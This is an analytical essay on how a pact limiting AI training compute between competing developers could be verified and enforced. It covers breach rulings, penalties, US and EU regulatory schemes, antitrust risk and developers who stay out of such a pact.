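If the verifier tells only A, B will keep limiting its own development while A disputes the result in private. If it tells B everything at once, B may start racing because of an alarm that, in the earlier example, had about an even chance of being false. One compromise is to send the full evidence to A and a standing panel, and to tell the other four companies only that a check has failed and when the panel will rule. Until then, A would have to stop training the model and using it internally. This delays an honest A by a few weeks, but it prevents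 a dishonest A from extending its head start during the dispute.

The verifier shouldn't make the final decision, because it would be judging its own work. The rivals shouldn't either, because a guilty verdict would stop a competitor. The five companies could instead appoint the panel at the start, before anybody knows who will be accused. Here the panel sends in a second team, which counts operations from the training code and finds that repeated calculations account for only 10²⁵ of them. A has therefore used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, 20 percent more than it was allowed.

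If everyone responded by racing, the agreement would end over a 20 percent excess. The panel could instead deduct operations from A's next limit. To make cheating unprofitable on average, it would have to deduct at least the excess divided by the chance of being caught. If that chance is 59 percent, A should lose about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If it is 20 percent, A should lose 10²⁶, its whole allowance for the next six months.

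The deduction means little to a company that expects the race to be over by July. The panel would do better to keep such a company's model frozen until the others have had time to match it. Because models are easy to copy, the verifier would have to keep checking that the company wasn't running the frozen one. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) went further than a freeze when it made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete face-recognition models it had built with customers' photos.

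A also needs a way to challenge a wrong ruling, but a company could use an appeal to avoid a ruling altogether. At the World Trade Organization, a government that wins a dispute can eventually get permission to retaliate in proportion to the harm. But the United States has blocked appointments to the organisation's appeals body, which has had too few members to hear new cases since December 2019. A government that loses can therefore appeal and wait indefinitely. A's appeal should go to people who weren't on the panel, and they should have perhaps two weeks to decide. If they miss the deadline, the panel's ruling should stand.

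### How existing schemes would treat the finding

No existing or proposed scheme was designed for an agreement between A and B, and they would treat A's breach very differently:

| Scheme | Is it binding? | What rivals see | What a failure triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | Audit reports go to the company's own board | The board makes sure the company fixes the problem |
| Industry standards body | Only if a law requires membership | Depends on its rules | Fines or exclusion, if it gets the powers of its financial model |
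| FRONTIER Act | Yes, if Congress passes it | A redacted yearly audit report | Fines, and emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's proposals | Yes, if Congress adopts them; Anthropic already follows some | Redacted reports by embedded evaluators | For Congress to settle |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | The company's own framework and reports | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
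| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Act is; signing the code is voluntary | At most, summaries of reports to the EU's AI Office | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and limits on sale |

Elon Musk signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with OpenAI's president and the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia. The accord covers SpaceX's xAI, which was missing from the employees' July statement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President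 Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) discusses a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that the White House released with leading AI companies. This commitment is probably the accord under another name, since the parties, timing and voluntary terms fit.

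The accord had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies have now agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. B could therefore learn in January that A had hired an auditor and still be waiting for a finding in June. The finding would go to A's directors, who have no duty to B.

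An industry body could deal with B's problem more directly. In July Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which stockbrokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a Bloomberg report from three days after Hassabis's proposal that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement.

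Bodies like FINRA can investigate their members, rule on violations, impose fines and expel firms, as the Cato Institute (2026) points out. Expulsion is a serious threat because most US brokers can hardly do business without belonging to FINRA. An AI developer expelled from a voluntary body could keep training models, so the body would need a law that made membership a condition of, for example, selling frontier models. FINRA also publishes its disciplinary actions, and a firm can appeal to an internal council, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling one firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Developers could write the rules and supply the expertise for a similar AI body, but it would probably have to leave its most severe penalties to the government.

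Critics of such bodies consider them opaque and unaccountable. The Washington Examiner made that case itself a year before publishing *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), which argues that such a body may suit AI because frontier AI moves faster than ordinary federal rulemaking. So far, the government has improvised instead. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic switch off a newly released model, Fable 5, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. A company can't adjust its conduct to avoid such consequences if it learns of the rule only afterwards.

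### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The FRONTIER Act covers the four choices in A's case most fully. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in the House in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists two more Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors. Its two main tiers depend on a developer's revenue and AI spending over three years. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI. For a very large developer, those thresholds rise to $5 billion and $10 billion.

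According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a large developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and have an outside auditor check every year that it has done so. A very large developer must also hire a licensed verifier, who can see its unredacted records at any time. If the verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

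The Secretary can then restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary can renew a final order only after making a new finding. The company can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. Breaking an order can cost $10 million per violation per day. This process limits how long a mistaken order can last, but the company stays restricted while it appeals.

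But the emergency powers wouldn't apply to A's breach, because using 20 percent too much compute isn't an imminent catastrophic risk. A could make the limit legally binding by writing it into its published framework. Each violation would then carry a fine of up to $1 million per day. A developer that has only just reached the top tier spends an average of about $9 million a day on AI, so each violation would add at most 11 percent to its costs. A could also change the framework to remove the limit. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives a developer up to 30 days after a major change to publish its reasons, so B might not learn why A had dropped the limit until a month after A began the larger run.

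The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 would probably fall outside that definition, going by the training figures it disclosed in December. The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce, could raise the threshold but not lower it, even though better algorithms are steadily reducing the compute needed to train a dangerous model. Congress would have to pass another law to cover models trained with less compute.

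The bill deals with some of the conflicts of interest that Gujarat's plants and Enron exposed. It bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, although the developer still hires and pays the auditor. It also gives licensed verifiers a good reason to report weaknesses, because a verifier loses its licence if the models it has checked turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy.

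What counts as adequate is much harder to settle. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree about that. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to are still notoriously difficult to build. A would find it much harder to dispute a count of operations.

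### Anthropic's principles, the states and the EU

Amodei bases his November proposals on five principles. Developers would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would control the pace of frontier development as a whole. These limits on speed matter most to A and B, because a breach like A's would then break a public rule, and B could complain about it without a private agreement. Amodei calls the proposals an early outline, and Anthropic has taken first steps towards following them voluntarily. If Anthropic's proposed rule against financial ties also rules out fees, it is stricter than the FRONTIER Act's ban on financial interests.

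Under California's SB 53, large developers must describe how they use outside assessors but don't have to be audited. The FRONTIER Act would require audits, but it would also bar states from imposing their own requirements for auditing, transparency or incident reporting on catastrophic risk. The summary from Trahan's office gives California's law and its counterparts in New York and Illinois as examples of the laws this restriction targets. B would gain a single national standard but could no longer rely on state rules if that standard proved weak.

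The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* notes that US companies have signed it. Signatories agree to bring in independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when they can't find a qualified one. The fines are large enough to matter, since they can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion. But rivals don't receive the full reports, which go to the AI Office, and the Act doesn't prohibit training faster than a competitor expected.

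### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without looking at their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks a coordinated pause could be the most useful safety measure available. But competitors who jointly stop developing a product are restricting output, which the Act was meant to prevent.

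A good motive may not protect A and B from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that the rule of reason doesn't allow a defence that competition itself is harmful. A and B would be making almost the same argument about AI.

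If B slows down on its own after learning that A has, it hasn't agreed to anything, and parallel conduct alone isn't illegal. Announcing in advance that it will slow down if A does is riskier. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, which printed coupon inserts for newspapers. Its executives had told investors on a public call that the company would stop fighting for market share and raise its prices if its only rival left its customers alone. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, although the rival had never accepted. An offer to slow down if others verifiably do so is similar in form, though its purpose is very different. A regulator might well leave it alone, but a cautious lawyer would worry about the risk.

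Passing information through a third party solves only part of the legal problem. If A and B exchange training plans directly, they can easily use them to coordinate prices or launches as well. A verifier that tells B only whether A stayed within the limit reveals much less. But A and B have still agreed to observe the limit, and courts have found illegal conspiracies that competitors organised through a go-between.

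B needs current information about one named competitor, which is far from what US antitrust agencies once considered safe. Their older guidance on health care protected surveys of prices and wages if a third party ran them, the data were more than three months old, and each published figure combined data from at least five providers, with none supplying more than a quarter of it. The agencies withdrew that guidance in 2023.

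Felstead discusses several remedies:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which gets joint research judged by the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss, where plaintiffs can normally claim three times as much. The law excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would allow restrictions that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.
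- Congress could copy its 2015 exemption for companies that share information about cyber threats. This would protect warnings about dangerous models, but probably not a joint slowdown.
- The Justice Department and the FTC could reissue the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. This would be quicker, but guidelines don't bind the courts.
- Developers could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan before they carry it out.

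A and B could ask for that review now. It would take a lot of work, but they would get an answer about their actual limit. The politics may also be favourable. Andrew Ferguson, who as an FTC commissioner voted against withdrawing the guidelines, is now a vice chair of the White House task force that agreed the accord's deadlines.

An industry body supervised by a federal agency might also avoid the antitrust problem. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law didn't apply to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. If Congress gave an agency similar power over a body that set limits on AI training, the developers could argue that the same reasoning protected them. A law that set the limits itself would be safer still, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than agreeing with each other.

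### Do such schemes protect the companies already ahead?

Antitrust law treats such agreements as suspect for good reason, since established companies may welcome rules that newcomers can't afford. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive endorsed mandatory outside reviews. The endorsement is equally consistent with sincere concern about safety and with an interest in keeping competitors out. Desai warns that small firms may be unable to pay for assessments. If an audit cost $20 million a year, it would add 0.6 percent to the costs of a developer that spends $3.3 billion a year and 20 percent to those of a start-up that spends $100 million.

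The usual reply to the cost objection is to exempt small companies, as the FRONTIER Act does. This deals with cost well, but as algorithms improve, a start-up that is exempt because it spends little may eventually be able to train a model as dangerous as those the rules were written for. Paying for audits from a common fund, with contributions in proportion to spending, would let the rules cover small developers without ruining them.

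The design of a pacing limit can also favour the leader. Suppose A scores 160 on a capability index and B scores 150. If both may advance by 7 points a year, B will stay 10 points behind for as long as the agreement lasts. If the agreement instead sets a ceiling of 160, B can continue at the recent rate of 14 points a year and catch up in about nine months. The ceiling answers the incumbency objection much better, but A is less likely to sign because it would have to give up its lead. A speed limit with a slightly higher allowance for followers might be acceptable to both.

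Another risk is that the leading developers will control the standards body. Lawfare describes the Frontier Model Forum as a partial foundation for such a body, because every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to it. But a new competitor could reasonably object to rules written by its rivals. That objection would be much weaker if the supervising agency had to approve each rule and could hear complaints from companies that aren't members.

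### Developers who stay out

An AI agreement that covered 95 percent of the world's chips could still fail if the remaining 5 percent belonged to a developer near the frontier. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed less coverage. It took effect once at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals, had ratified it. That worked because each country's emissions added to the same damage, so covering two-thirds of them helped a lot.

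The strongest outsider's lag and the size of the members' slowdown matter more. The outsider in the earlier example, six months behind, needed a year to catch members going at half speed. If the members went at 80 percent of full speed, it would need two and a half years. Members can therefore tolerate an outsider for much longer during a mild slowdown than during a pause. This assumes that the outsider doesn't speed up by stealing the members' methods or hiring their staff.

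The Montreal Protocol restricted its members' trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out, and eventually every country joined. Members of an AI agreement might similarly deny outsiders advanced chips, cloud computing or customers. Private companies that organised such a boycott would create an antitrust problem, so governments would have to impose the restrictions.

The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Amodei wants it to keep those controls while seeking coordination with China on AI safety. He thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The controls can help American companies pace their development, because they keep Chinese developers further behind. But they also make an agreement less attractive to China. If a Chinese developer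 will face the same controls whether or not it accepts inspectors, it gains little by letting them in. Selling it chips in small batches, each after a clean report, would give it a reason to comply, but the United States would lose some of the advantage that Amodei wants to protect.

Governments have taken small steps. Amodei welcomed the White House's move to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This could help after another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but B couldn't use it to find out whether a Chinese rival was training a larger model. In November, several governments agreed in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

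Conditional commitments let developers start without everybody. Suppose each of five developers will pace its development only if enough of the others do. Two of them need at least two partners, two need three, and the last needs all four others. Nobody will start if they wait for each other, but every condition is met if each gives its condition to a neutral body that puts all the commitments into effect on the same day.

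The arrangement can survive some refusals. If the developer that needs four partners drops out, each of the others still has three, which is enough. If one of the two that need three then leaves as well, the other no longer has enough partners and leaves too. The last two then have only each other and give up, which ends the agreement. The neutral body could work this out in advance and would know which company it most needed to persuade.

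The members also need a condition about outsiders, such as permission to speed up if an outsider's best model comes within three months of their own. An outsider accepts no inspectors, so the members would have to estimate the gap from its released models, its chip purchases and satellite images of its data centres. An unreleased model could overtake theirs unnoticed. The members could allow for this by assuming that the outsider's best model is, say, four months ahead of anything it has released. They would then have to stop pacing when its released models were still seven months behind. If those models were already closer than that, the agreement could not begin.
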